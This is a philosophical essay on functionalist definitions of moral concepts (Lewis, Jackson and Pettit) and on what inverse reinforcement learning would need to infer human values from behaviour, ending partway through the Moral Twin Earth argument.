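# Functionalist definitions of normative concepts and learning human values from behaviour

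## Defining by role and inferring from behaviour

People use normative concepts to say what is right, good or valuable, or what someone ought to do. Functionalist definitions explain such concepts through a role, meaning a pattern of causes, effects and inferences. On this approach, "right" refers to whatever property fills the role people give to rightness. Philosophers first developed the idea to explain the mind. A functionalist defines pain as the state, whatever it consists of, that injury usually causes and that usually leads to wincing, complaint and a wish for relief. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit later defined "right" in the same way, by its place in everyday moral opinion.

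Some computer scientists want machines to learn what people care about by observing what people do, because a hand-written list of human aims will probably contain errors, and even small errors can lead a capable machine to bad results. Their main technique is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) describes IRL as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour.

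To infer values from behaviour, however, researchers need to know what they are looking for. If a woman smokes every day and says that she wants to stop, a researcher can record both facts in full and still not know which of them shows her values, or what would make one answer correct. A definition by role might supply the missing account of what the researcher is trying to find.

### Definition by role

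The British philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to rewrite a theory without its special terms, and the American philosopher David Lewis turned this into a general way of defining those terms. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explains it with a detective story. A detective tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Among other things, he says that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y and Z conferred last week in a bar in Reading, and that on Tuesday night Y set a time bomb in the attic and X then gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The guests have never heard the three names before, and the detective never explains them, but the guests know what the names mean because X is whoever did the things that X does in the story, and likewise for Y and Z.

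Lewis makes a procedure of this. Write the whole theory as one long sentence, and sort its vocabulary into the new terms that the theory introduces (here "X", "Y" and "Z") and the old terms that the audience already understood. Old terms need not describe anything observable. "Bomb" and "attic" are old terms, but so are "because" and any mathematics the detective uses. If $t$ stands for the list of new terms, the theory has the form $T[t]$. Now replace each new term with a variable, which gives $T[x]$, and put "there exist" in front:

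$$\exists x\; T[x]$$

This is the theory's Ramsey sentence. Anyone who asserts it is committed to there being some three people who did all these things, and to nothing about what they are called. Lewis adds that the three must be the only such trio, since the detective spoke as if each name had one bearer. The definition of the new terms is then

$$t = \text{the one and only } x \text{ such that } T[x].$$

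Suppose the guests learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and no other trio, did what the story describes. It follows by logic alone that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. Lewis holds that scientists identified light with electromagnetic radiation by the same kind of inference, and he expects them to identify mental states with brain states the same way.

The three names get their meanings together. Part of what makes someone X is that he gave Z the pipe, and part of what makes someone Z is that he took it from X. Variables replace all the new terms at once, so the definition contains only old terms and isn't circular. A guest doesn't have to understand "Z" before she can understand "X". Moral words depend on one another in the same way ("right" on "fair", "fair" on "deserve"), which is a large part of why the method appeals to philosophers who want to define them.

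Lewis calls whatever fills a role its occupant. Plum, Peacock and Mustard are perfect occupants if every detail of the story is true of them. Real theories seldom have perfect occupants. Suppose the detective got one detail wrong, and Y actually went up to the attic at 11:37. "Y" still plainly names someone, even though the story is strictly true of nobody. For Lewis, the terms refer to whatever comes nearest to fitting the theory, provided that it comes near enough and that nothing else comes equally near. He admits that "near enough" is hard to analyse, and he gives no measure of it. If nothing comes near enough, the names refer to nothing, as "the moon of Venus" does. They also refer to nothing if two trios fit equally well, like "the moon of Mars", since Mars has two. Names that fail in either way still have a meaning, because the audience knows whom they would refer to if the story were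 true.

For the mind, the theory in question is folk psychology, the shared everyday account of how beliefs, desires and sensations arise and lead to action. Lewis proposes to collect its platitudes, the claims that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Examples are that people in a given state of mind who receive a given stimulus tend to act in a certain way, and that toothache is a kind of pain. A few platitudes may be false, so he asks only that most of them hold. He calls the story that someone invented folk psychology as a theory a myth, but bets that words for mental states mean what they would have meant if the story were true. One consequence is that if folk psychology were badly wrong, all these words would fail to name anything, and there would be no beliefs or pains.

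In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow (2024) describe how philosophers apply the method to ethics. They replace folk psychology with folk morality, the shared and partly unspoken opinions about which acts are right, how moral claims bear on each other and how they motivate people. "Right" then refers to the "best deserver" of the rightness role, the property that comes closest to filling it, provided it comes close enough. Elliott and Isserow stress that popular moral opinion can still be mistaken on this account. It may treat two properties as one, as everyday physics does with weight and mass, or class an act as obligatory when it is merely permissible. Such errors are possible because opinions about which acts are obligatory are only one part of the role of "obligatory", and the property that best fills the whole role may not match that part.

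"Role" has a second meaning that is easily confused with this one. Arsenic fills the role that people assign to poison because those who swallow it fall ill. This is the role of a property in a theory about the world. The concept of poison also has a role in a person's thinking. Someone who thinks "this glass is poisoned" will put the glass down and warn the others, even if it is harmless. With moral words, the first kind of role concerns which property of actions fits what people believe about rightness. The second concerns what leads a person to judge an act right, what she infers from that judgement and how far it moves her. Two communities could give a word the same weight in deciding what to do and still hold different theories about which acts it applies to. When the smoker tells herself that she ought to stop, that thought has some role in her deliberation, however weak, and one can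 describe the role without first knowing which property "ought" refers to.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program, called the agent, learns how to act by collecting rewards. A state is a situation the agent can be in, such as a car's position and speed on a road. An action is something it can do there, such as braking, and each action leads to further states with certain probabilities. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A reward function scores states or actions by how much the agent is taken to want them. Some papers, such as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), score whole steps from one state to the next. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The value of a state under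 a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on, and a policy is optimal if no other policy does better from any state.

Reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward function, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does the reverse. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces the problem to Kalman's 1964 work on the control of engineered systems. Ng and Russell gave it its present form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where the task is to recover the reward function behind observed behaviour that is assumed to be optimal. They wanted the reward function and not just a copy of the behaviour because they saw it as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). A program that only copies a driver's movements fails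 when the traffic changes, but one that has learned how much she minds delay, and how much more she minds hitting someone, can work out what to do on a road she never drove.

Ng and Russell's central result gives the exact condition that a reward must meet. Number the actions so that the observed policy always takes action $a_1$, and let the table $P_{a_1}$ hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under that action. List the rewards of the states as a vector $R$. The value of each state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, and solving for $V$ gives $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when the agent could never gain by switching to some other action $a$ for one step, so $P_{a_1} V$ must be at least as large as $P_a V$ in every state. Putting in the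 expression for $V$ yields the condition, for every other action $a$:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

The sign $\succeq$ means that every entry on the left is zero or more.

If $R$ is zero in every state, the left side is zero and the condition holds whatever the agent did. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this solution degenerate because it makes every other policy optimal as well. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains the intuition that any policy is as good as any other to an agent with no rewards at stake. Any constant reward has the same effect. An agent who cared about nothing might also happen to behave just like one who cared about something, so a method that always recognised the indifferent agent would misjudge some agents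 who are not indifferent.

Ruling out zero by hand leaves a great many rewards in place, as the smoker's case shows in miniature. Give her two states, having just smoked and having just gone without, and two actions, lighting up and refraining, each of which leads for certain to the matching state. Her policy is always to light up. With these numbers Ng and Russell's condition shrinks to

$$R(\text{smoked}) \geq R(\text{went without}).$$

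Rewards of 1 for smoking and 0 for going without satisfy the condition, as do rewards of 0 and −100, or 5 and 4.99. An observer therefore cannot tell from the smoker's behaviour whether she loves cigarettes, dreads being without them or hardly cares. The condition excludes only a higher reward for going without, which is the natural way to represent what she says she wants. Including speech among her actions would not make her testimony count, because an algorithm that assumes optimal behaviour would treat "I want to stop" as another action she takes to maximise her reward.

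Ng and Russell knew that many solutions fit the same behaviour and proposed ways to choose among them. Their method favours rewards, within a fixed bound on size, that make the observed action better than the next best one by a wide margin. It also subtracts a penalty for large rewards to keep the answer simple. A computer can find the best-scoring rewards quickly by linear programming. For the smoker, arithmetic on their formula gives only two kinds of answer, apart from a tie at the boundary between them. With a light penalty, smoking gets the highest reward that the bound allows and going without gets the lowest. With a heavy penalty, both get zero. The researcher chooses between these answers by setting the penalty, since nothing about the smoker settles the choice.

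Later methods drop the assumption of perfect choice and suppose that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, with some noise. This helps rule out the zero reward. If the smoker were indifferent, a noisy model would predict that she lights up about half the time, so her daily habit is evidence against indifference. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* accordingly warns against thinking that constant rewards can explain any behaviour in every framework, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, offer a way to resolve the ambiguity for a class of noisy models. Some ambiguity remains, however. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) still describes the problem as ill-posed under three common models of choice, one optimal and two noisy, because in each a set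 of rewards fits the same policy. Noisy models also make one problem worse in the smoker's case, because the more regularly she smokes, the more strongly they support the conclusion that she prefers smoking.

### Learning a complete goal

An engineer who wants a helicopter to fly as an expert flies it can use any of the rewards that produce that flying. The choice of reward matters more in ambitious value learning. *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post in an online discussion of AI safety, describes this as learning from human behaviour an explicit utility function (a score for whole histories of the world) that captures what humans care about, and then having an AI maximise it. Imitation can at best match human performance, but an AI with the right utility function could exceed it and make the world better for people than they could have made it themselves.

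To focus on what is possible in principle, the post assumes that the learner has unlimited computing power and data. The learner can even put a person in any simulated situation, with false memories of her life so far, and see what she does. The remaining difficulty is telling aims from errors. To do better than people, a machine must act differently from them, and it should do so where they go wrong by their own standards, so it needs a model of their mistakes. It should help the smoker stop if her smoking is a mistake, but leave her alone if she wants to smoke and talks of quitting only out of politeness. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell themselves named imperfect behaviour as an important problem for further work. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann later proved that a person's preferences cannot be determined from behaviour, even by favouring simpler explanations.

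### Two tests for a definition of value

Someone who wants to define the target of such learning can go wrong in two ways, and each suggests a test.

The circularity test checks whether a definition relies on the notion it defines, or on an unexplained normative word such as "ideal" or "rational". In Lewis's terms, we check the old vocabulary that remains after variables replace the terms being defined. If "good" remains in a definition of "right", the definition will help only those who already understand "good". Such a definition may still be true. Lewis remarks that one could correctly define colours by the sensations they cause, and colour sensations by the colours that cause them, although nobody could learn what either kind of word means from the circle. A programmer faces the same problem as someone trying to learn those words, since she has to state the target in terms that a machine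 can work with.

The discussion beneath *What is ambitious value learning?* contains a good example of how the problem recurs. In response to the objection that humans have no "true utility function", one participant suggested replacing the phrase with the utility function that encodes the optimal actions for the best possible universe. Another answered that the new phrase was just as obscure, because both contained normative terms he did not know how to reduce. The first agreed that he had been speaking normatively.

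G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that no definition of "good" in natural terms can succeed. He held that, whatever natural property a philosopher proposes, a competent speaker can acknowledge that a thing has it and still sensibly ask whether the thing is good. Nobody who understands the words can ask in the same way whether an unmarried man is a bachelor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) sets out several replies. Michael Smith argues that a correct analysis can be far from obvious, since otherwise every analysis in philosophy would be either trivial or false. Finlay adds that if "good" has a correct analysis, the question should feel open for every other candidate, so we should expect a long run of failures. These replies leave room for a definition in natural terms, but any particular definition still needs its own support.

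A definition passes the behaviour test if it allows two agents who would act alike in every situation to differ in their values. Suppose two women smoke the same number of cigarettes, say the same things about quitting, and would go on matching in any possible situation. One has a settled wish to stop, but her craving always overrides it. The other enjoys smoking and has learned to say what doctors like to hear. A definition that equates a person's values with whatever reward Ng and Russell's method returns must give both women the same values, because the method takes only the policy as input. Treating the reward as a hidden fact about each woman would allow them to differ, but someone would then have to explain what that fact consists in, which the mathematics of IRL does not specify.

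A behaviourist can object that the test asks for too much. A policy covers far more than smoking, including what each woman would say after a year of reflection and whether she would take a pill that ended the craving. If the two women agree in all of that, perhaps no difference worth caring about remains. A proposal in the same online discussion, similar in spirit, is to learn first how people say they want their lives to go, and then to learn their full values only from lives of that kind. The reply there was that this assumes its own model of mistakes, in which people may err in anything they do except in what they say about how they want to live, and that this model could also be false. The reply seems right, and it shows what the test is for. A definition that fails the test can still yield a goal that serves people well, but someone has then chosen which behaviour to trust, and the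 definition identifies nothing in the person that would make that choice correct or incorrect.

Definitions by role can distinguish the two women. The platitudes that Lewis collects connect mental states with each other as well as with stimuli and bodily movements, so two people can have different inner states even if they would behave identically in every situation. One woman wants to stop because of what she believes about her health, and would act on that wish if her craving were weaker, while the other has no state with those causes and effects.

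## Jackson and Pettit's definition of "right" by its place in folk morality

Jackson and Pettit applied Lewis's method to moral words in the 1990s and called the result moral functionalism. *Moral Functionalism and Moral Motivation* (1995) starts from the claim that people who call an act right or fair are expressing a belief, not just a feeling, and that evidence and reasoning can count against that belief. Jackson developed the view in his 1998 book *From Metaphysics to Ethics*, and he and Pettit restated it in *Moral Functionalism* (2023). On their definition, an act is right if it has the property that fills the rightness role in folk morality. The definition concerns acts, and would settle what it takes for the smoker to be correct when she thinks that she ought to stop, but it would not tell a researcher what she wants.

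### Three kinds of clause

Jackson and Pettit sort the opinions that make up folk morality into three kinds of clause. Input clauses lead from facts described without moral words to moral verdicts. Their examples are that killing is typically wrong, that inflicting suffering is bad, and that people very often ought to tell the truth. Internal-role clauses connect moral matters with one another. One candidate is that an agent ought to take the best option. Many people reject it because the best option can require too great a sacrifice from the agent, but Jackson and Pettit point out that the same people probably accept another clause of this kind, that doing what is best is always permissible. Output clauses connect moral belief with action. For example, people who believe that they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

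Philosophers disagree about how closely moral belief is tied to action. Some hold that nobody can believe she ought to do something without being at least inclined to do it, while others think the belief and the inclination only tend to go together, perhaps weakly. van Roojen (1995), in a review of the original article, describes how Jackson and Pettit tried to do justice to both sides. A person can believe that an act is right by understanding the functionalist definition and concluding that the act meets it, and this may not motivate her. She can also believe it by being disposed to treat similar cases alike, to regard fairer options as more likely to be right, and to want right options more than less right ones. This second kind of belief has to affect what she wants, because wanting right options more is part of it.

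### A folk morality of five sentences

Nobody has written out the whole of folk morality, but five sentences are enough to show how the definition works. Suppose that these are all the moral opinions of some community:

1. Returning a lost wallet is right. (input)
2. Setting fire to a cat for fun is cruel. (input)
3. Every cruel act is wrong. (internal role)
4. No act is both right and wrong. (internal role)
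5. People who believe that an act is wrong tend to avoid it. (output)

Replacing the moral words "right", "wrong" and "cruel" with variables gives the Ramsey sentence: there are properties $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ such that returning a lost wallet has $x_1$, setting fire to a cat for fun has $x_3$, every act with $x_3$ also has $x_2$, no act has both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and people who believe that an act has $x_2$ tend to avoid it.

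To define "right" for folk morality as a whole, let $T(M_1, \ldots, M_n)$ be one long sentence that joins all the clauses, where $M_1$ to $M_n$ are the moral terms. Jackson and Pettit's 2023 formula is

$$y \text{ is right if and only if } \exists x_1 \ldots \exists x_n\,[\,y \text{ has } x_i \;\&\; T(x_1, \ldots, x_n)\,]$$

where $x_i$ is the variable that replaced "rightness". In the five-sentence community, an act is right if three properties fit the description above and the act has $x_1$.

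The properties of causing no pain, causing pain and causing pain for amusement could fill the roles of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ respectively. Returning a wallet causes no pain, and burning a cat for fun causes pain for amusement. Whatever causes pain for amusement causes pain, no act both causes pain and causes none, and people tend to avoid what they believe will cause pain. If these properties are the occupants, paying a debt is right and pulling out a child's bad tooth is wrong. Most readers will reject the verdict about the tooth, but their judgement relies on an input clause that this community lacks. If the community adopted that clause, it would need a different set of occupants.

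The definition has no moral words to the right of "if and only if", so someone who had never learned a moral word could still understand it. It passes the circularity test if we have removed all the moral words, but we may not know which words those are. Brandom (2006), in *Jackson—Week 6*, imagines a law that forbids us to evaluate a candidate for office and allows us only to describe her. It is unclear whether this law would let us call her honest, reliable or a junkie. Van Roojen raises the same difficulty about "rational" and "reason". If such words stay in the definition, a critic can say that Jackson and Pettit have explained "right" using other normative words.

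### What the definition explains and what it leaves open

Two acts can't differ only morally. If one deserves punishment and the other doesn't, they must differ in something else, such as what the agents intended or what happened as a result. Philosophers call this the supervenience of the moral on the non-moral, and Jackson and Pettit note that hardly anyone denies it. Their definition explains why it is true. If two acts are alike in every way that we can specify without moral words, then either both have a property that fills the place of "right" or neither does, because the formula specifies having such a property without moral words. By the definition, then, both acts are right or neither is. Anyone who understands the definition can work this out without investigating any particular act.

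Philosophers who reject moral functionalism have their own explanation of supervenience. Hatzimoysis (2002), in *Analytical Descriptivism Revisited*, points out that someone who denies that there are moral properties can treat supervenience as a rule of consistency, under which it is irrational to describe two acts identically and then judge them differently. Supervenience therefore gives only modest support to Jackson and Pettit.

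In 1998 Jackson also argued from supervenience to the conclusion that moral properties are descriptive. For any moral sentence, each possible world in which it is true could be described completely without moral words, and the descriptions joined with "or". The joined description is true in exactly the same worlds as the moral sentence, since otherwise two worlds could match in every non-moral respect and differ morally, which supervenience rules out. Brandom replies that there may be uncountably many possible worlds, and that it is unclear what a language with sentences of that length would be like. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that Jackson's conclusion about properties requires a stronger and more doubtful kind of supervenience than the one he cites. Even if the argument succeeds, it would not help anyone find out which acts are right, because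 writing the description requires already knowing in which worlds the moral sentence is true.

Moral functionalism doesn't imply that anything is right. The definition states what an act would have to be like to be right, and an act can be like that only if the Ramsey sentence is true. Jackson and Pettit show how someone could accept their definition and still deny that any act is right. She might insist on a very strong output clause, on which nobody can believe that an act is right without wanting someone to do it. She might then argue that no property satisfies this clause, since for any property, a person could believe that an act has it and not care.

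Jackson and Pettit would rather relax the clause. Physicists once took it to be part of the meaning of "atom" that atoms could not be split. When they split atoms, they kept the word and gave up that part of its meaning. Jackson and Pettit think that some property probably comes near enough to filling the rightness role in the same way. They add that J. L. Mackie argued in the first part of a 1977 book that nothing fills the moral roles, but then discussed ethical questions in the second part as if something came near enough.

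### Support from moral debate and from usefulness

Jackson and Pettit's simplest argument for the definition is that it explains how people argue about moral theories. Their main example is classical utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Critics appeal to input clauses when they object that a utilitarian could approve of punishing someone she knows to be innocent, and that she may not give her own children any special weight. They also object that utilitarians require people to do what is best however much they must sacrifice, which conflicts with a popular internal-role clause. A further objection, which concerns output clauses, is that no human being could live up to this requirement. Utilitarians reply to each objection that the conflict disappears after careful reflection. If they could show this for every conflict, Jackson and Pettit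 say, it would be "game over", and nobody would know what further evidence to ask for. We should expect this if the clauses give "right" its meaning.

We might expect the same if the clauses were only very good evidence about rightness. Laskowski and Finlay, in *Conceptual Analysis in Metaethics*, think that Jackson's approach gets the order of explanation backwards. They find it more natural to suppose that people often recognise wrongness when they see it, and that this is how they know that inflicting suffering for fun is wrong. Jackson and Pettit ask anyone who separates the meaning of moral words from the clauses what else could fix that meaning. A speaker's intention to use "wrong" as others do can't be enough, because intentions can fail. This reply has some force, but the argument from debate is then weaker than Jackson and Pettit suggest, because it depends on there being no better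 theory of how moral words get their meaning.

They also argue from the usefulness of moral language. In the 1890s Samuel Alexander compared the feeling of obligation with pain. Pain draws attention to damage and makes people act to limit it, and Alexander thought the feeling of obligation similarly leads people to act in ways that keep a society working. Jackson and Pettit deny that any such feeling exists, but they keep his question of why people came to have moral words. Unlike a hermit, who can do as he likes, people who live together need acceptable ways to settle whose interests should give way.

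Jackson and Pettit argue that moral thinking could have developed because it met this need only if acts had properties that communities benefited from promoting, people could reason about these properties, and their beliefs about them had some influence on what they did. The input, internal-role and output clauses describe these conditions. They make a comparison with money. If we ask what something would have to be like to develop as money did and to do what money does, the answer will define money without using the word. Asking the same question about moral language should give their definition of "right".

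The argument gives some reason to expect that the moral roles have occupants, since it would be strange if words that help people cooperate marked no real differences between acts. However, false beliefs can be useful too. A village might stay peaceful because everyone believes that a god punishes theft, but that would not show that the god exists. Jackson and Pettit also write that moral language makes things "go better", which is itself an evaluation. They avoid this circularity when they speak of survival and cooperation instead, but then a rule that kept a community alive by enslaving a minority would seem to meet the standard.

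### Moore's open question

Moore's objection to defining "good" in natural terms applies to "right" as well. According to Laskowski and Finlay, the objection rests on the premise that a correct definition must be self-evident to anyone competent with the concept. Moore also concluded from the objection that goodness is a simple property that nobody can analyse.

Jackson's 1998 reply, which Hatzimoysis quotes, was that competent people can doubt a correct answer if it takes a long calculation to reach. Hatzimoysis gives the example of a sum of eleven numbers, where someone who understands every numeral can still wonder whether the total is right. Even the five-sentence community would have to check five clauses and look for rival properties to find out whether causing no pain is the property that fills the place of "right". Doing the same for real folk morality would take an enormous amount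 of work, so it isn't surprising that the question feels open.

Hatzimoysis thinks the comparison with arithmetic fails. Nobody disputes that both sides of the sum refer to numbers, but philosophers do dispute whether "right" refers to a property, and whether moral properties are of the same kind as natural ones. He is correct that a sum can't settle these disputes. But Moore claimed that an open question rules out a definition. To refute this, Jackson needs only one kind of case in which people can sensibly doubt something true by definition, and arithmetic provides it. Hatzimoysis's stronger point is that, even if Moore's argument fails, the functionalist must still show that moral claims are descriptions.

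Suppose that an act has whatever property best fits the moral opinions of our society. Jackson and Pettit have to say that the act is right, at least if "our society" means people who have thought hard enough. Many people would hesitate to agree because they suspect that the opinions themselves are bad, not because the calculation is long. Jackson's answer is to use an improved version of folk morality. But another problem arises even if nobody doubts any clause of folk morality.

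### Several sets of properties that fit

In a country that outlaws cruelty to animals, properties that concern the law fit the five sentences as well as properties that concern pain.

| Moral word | Occupant concerning pain | Occupant concerning law |
|---|---|---|
| right | causes no pain | breaks no law |
| wrong | causes pain | breaks the law |
| cruel | causes pain for amusement | breaks the law with violence |

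Setting fire to a cat violently breaks this country's law, returning a wallet breaks no law, and people tend to avoid what they believe to be illegal. The other two sentences hold as well. But a cutting remark to a mourner causes pain and breaks no law, so it is wrong if the occupants of the roles concern pain and right if they concern the law.

Jackson and Pettit's 2023 formula handles this badly because it requires at least one set of properties to fit, but not only one. The remark breaks no law, and "breaks no law" fills the place of "right" in a set that fits, so the remark is right by the formula. It also causes pain, so it is wrong by the matching formula for "wrong". Yet the community believes that no act is both. The 1995 version, as van Roojen reports it, does require unique occupants, as Lewis had. But then "right" refers to nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" refers to nothing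 because Mars has two moons, so nobody in the community has ever done anything right.

Laskowski and Finlay call this the permutation problem and credit it to Michael Smith's 1994 work. If we remove the sentences about the wallet and the cat from the example and add that every unfair act is wrong, "cruel" and "unfair" have exactly the same connections to everything else. The problem gets its name because any pair of properties that fits the two terms then also fits with the properties exchanged, so cheating at cards could be the cruel act and burning the cat the unfair one.

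The natural reply is that real folk morality has thousands of input clauses, which tie each moral word to particular kinds of act. If the community adds that mocking a mourner is wrong, the properties concerning the law no longer fit. If it adds that pulling out a bad tooth is right, the ones concerning pain no longer fit either. Williamson objects that a folk morality with many strict clauses may have no occupants, while one weak enough to be sure of having some may have several. Many real input clauses are hedged, as when Jackson and Pettit say that killing is *typically* wrong, and a hedged clause rules out fewer properties. Hatzimoysis suspects that keeping only the clauses that all moral systems share would leave trivia, such as that the virtuous person does the morally right thing, which would not single out any property.

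Another way to exclude rivals is to replace fewer words with variables. If "cruel" keeps its ordinary meaning in the five sentences, the properties concerning the law are excluded, because mocking a mourner is cruel but legal, and everything cruel has to be wrong. Van Roojen noticed the drawback of doing this with words like "rational". Keeping more evaluative words makes alternative occupants harder to find, which helps with the permutation problem, but it also reduces less of the evaluative to the natural, which makes the circularity test harder to pass.

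Jackson and Pettit (2023) do not directly answer the permutation problem, though they allow that there may be "a degree of indeterminacy" in ethics. They have in mind several moral theories that people might end up with, but one could treat several sets of occupants for a single theory in a similar way. An act would count as right only if it is right on every set that fits. Returning the wallet would then be right and burning the cat wrong, while the remark to the mourner would be neither. This removes the contradiction and keeps moral words out of the definition. It also gives no verdict on any act that the sets classify differently, and nobody knows how many such acts there would be for real folk morality. A philosopher may accept that, but the definition does not help someone who has to act in one of those cases.

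### Mature folk morality

Current folk morality contains inconsistencies and prejudices, and Jackson doesn't want to define "right" by them. In 1998 he introduced mature folk morality, which is what folk morality will become through debate and critical reflection, or would become if people continued the process and didn't die out too soon. People would adjust general principles and judgements about particular cases until the two agreed, and he hoped they would reach something like consensus. Jackson uses this mature version to fill in $T$. In 2023 Jackson and Pettit added that people reach it partly by giving up "attitudes we rightly realize need to be jettisoned".

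"Rightly" is a moral or at least normative word, so the definition is circular if it needs that word. Robinson, in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, argues that the definition does seem to need it. If mature folk morality is whatever people will or would come to believe, the debate might end in what he calls a "bogus" result, for example if one party controlled all the schools for a century and everyone came to agree with it. To exclude such results, Jackson must say how folk morality *should* develop. Hatzimoysis makes the same complaint about words such as "critical" reflection and "open and fair" debate. If "fair" means whatever kind of debate leads to the moral truth, the claim that fair debate leads there is trivially true. If it means more, Jackson has to explain it without normative words.

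He could try to do this by listing conditions, such as that everyone hears every argument, nobody is under threat, and nobody has false beliefs about matters of fact. Each condition is descriptive enough for a social scientist to check. But someone has to choose the list, and Robinson adds that ordinary people must be committed enough to its conditions for the outcome to express what they mean by "right" now. Otherwise the definition would apply to a word that philosophers had invented.

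A more thoroughly functionalist answer treats "rightly" and "fair" like all the other moral words. People already have opinions about how to change one's mind well, such as that an argument shouldn't succeed because the speaker shouts, and that a judge shouldn't rule in his own case. If these opinions belong to folk morality, they are further clauses of it, and variables can replace "fair" and "rightly" just as they replace "right". Current folk morality would then contain the standards for its own improvement. This would remove the circle, but the permutation problem would return for the words that describe good debate, and different standards of debate might lead to different mature moralities. Present opinions about how to argue would also have a special authority over the rest.

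Jackson and Pettit are not sure that people's moral views will converge. They note that people who write books on ethics must hope to persuade someone, but they allow that there may turn out to be several mature moralities. In that case, people who seem to disagree about what is right would sometimes be talking about different things.

### What a learner would have to observe

According to Jackson and Pettit, parents teach children all three kinds of clause. Parents point out good and bad acts and the features that make them so, show how to reason with moral words, and indicate how to behave if one accepts a moral judgement. A machine learning folk morality from people would need data of each kind.

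To learn the input clauses, a learner would need people's verdicts on acts described without moral words. Robinson discusses several ways philosophers can collect such material. They can gather the truisms people recite, but some of these come from religion or popular philosophy and have little effect on how people use moral words. They can watch how people apply moral words in daily life, which is a huge task. Or they can ask about invented cases that isolate the feature in dispute, although people's theories may influence their answers. A learner could compare answers to invented cases with daily usage, and trust a truism only if it helps to predict both.

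The machine can learn internal-role clauses from the inferences people accept. For example, it can observe whether someone who admits that a division was unfair also withdraws her claim that it was right, or which opinion she gives up when she finds that three of her moral opinions can't all be true. To learn output clauses, the machine needs data on both what people believe they ought to do and what they then do. A record of meals will show that a man stopped eating meat, but not whether he stopped because he thought he ought to, because meat became expensive, or because his doctor frightened him. The clause about vegetarians applies only if he stopped because of a moral belief.

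Choices alone supply at most the action half of the output clauses. They come without moral labels, so they include neither the verdicts needed to learn the input clauses nor the inferences needed to learn the internal ones. Recorded speech would help only if the learner treated "that was unfair" as a verdict that the speaker believes. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm does not do this, and the sentence alone does not show that the speaker is sincere.

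On this definition, what is right can therefore differ completely from what people choose. The smoker could smoke in every situation anyone could devise, and it could still be true that she ought to stop. At least on the 1995 account, two women who would act alike in every situation could also differ in whether they believe that smoking is wrong, because the dispositions that make up moral beliefs include inferences and desires that need not show in anything a person does.

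Even perfect data of all three kinds would give the learner only current folk morality. To work out mature folk morality, it would also have to study how people change their moral opinions in response to new arguments and facts, and distinguish improvements from corruptions. It could record whether people later approve of having changed their minds, but this wouldn't reliably distinguish the two, because converts to a cult usually approve of their conversion.

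## Moral Twin Earth and the question of whose moral role counts

Jackson and Pettit define "right" by folk morality, but different communities could have different folk moralities, and the word would then refer to a different property in each. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons think this ruins the definition. Since the early 1990s they have used a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth to argue that theories of this kind wrongly imply that real moral disagreements are misunderstandings. The thought experiment also matters to anyone who wants a machine to learn from people what "right" means, because it shows that they must specify which people the machine should learn from.

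### Two planets

Horgan and Timmons adapted a story by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. On a planet called Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water, and people call it "water", but it is made of XYZ rather than H₂O. If a visitor from Earth says "Water is H₂O" and a local replies "No, it isn't", both are right and they don't contradict each other, because each is talking about the liquid that he calls "water".

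Now suppose that the two planets differ in their moral opinions instead of their rivers. People on both planets use the words "good", "right" and "obligatory" when they reason about well-being. They tend to do what they call "right", and they usually treat moral considerations as more important than any others. But folk morality on Earth is broadly consequentialist, judging acts by their results. On the other planet it is broadly deontological, with duties and prohibitions that hold even when breaking them would do more good. *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons, 1996) uses Martians as the second community, and neither community would adopt the other's theory however well it reflected.

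Elliott and Isserow retell the story with Sonya, from Earth, and Kano, from the planet Outworld. Sonya says "Giving to charity is obligatory", and Kano says "Giving to charity is not obligatory". Each statement is true according to the speaker's own folk morality. Most people who hear the story think that Sonya and Kano disagree. Horgan and Timmons add that if humans and Martians learned each other's languages and began to trade and live together, they would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morality.

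This reaction depends on people using the words similarly on both planets. Elliott and Isserow imagine Outworlders who call an act "right" only if it involves vigorous exercise, and who say that "obligatory" acts promote fat loss. We would conclude that the Outworlders were talking about fitness.

Horgan and Timmons also give an example from Earth. Putnam described a colleague, Robert Nozick, who held that all government spending on welfare, including public schools, is morally impermissible. Putnam and Nozick had both thought carefully about their positions, and Horgan and Timmons find it very unlikely that further thought would have led the two men to agree. If their moral standards were fundamentally different, and standards determine meaning, then Putnam and Nozick were not contradicting each other about welfare.

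### The argument against moral functionalism

The 1996 article is about other philosophers, chiefly Richard Boyd and David Brink, who compare moral words with scientific ones. Horgan and Timmons turned to Jackson's view in *Analytical moral functionalism meets moral twin earth* (2009). Their argument has five premises:

1. If moral functionalism is true, a community's moral words refer to whatever best fills their roles in that community's folk morality.
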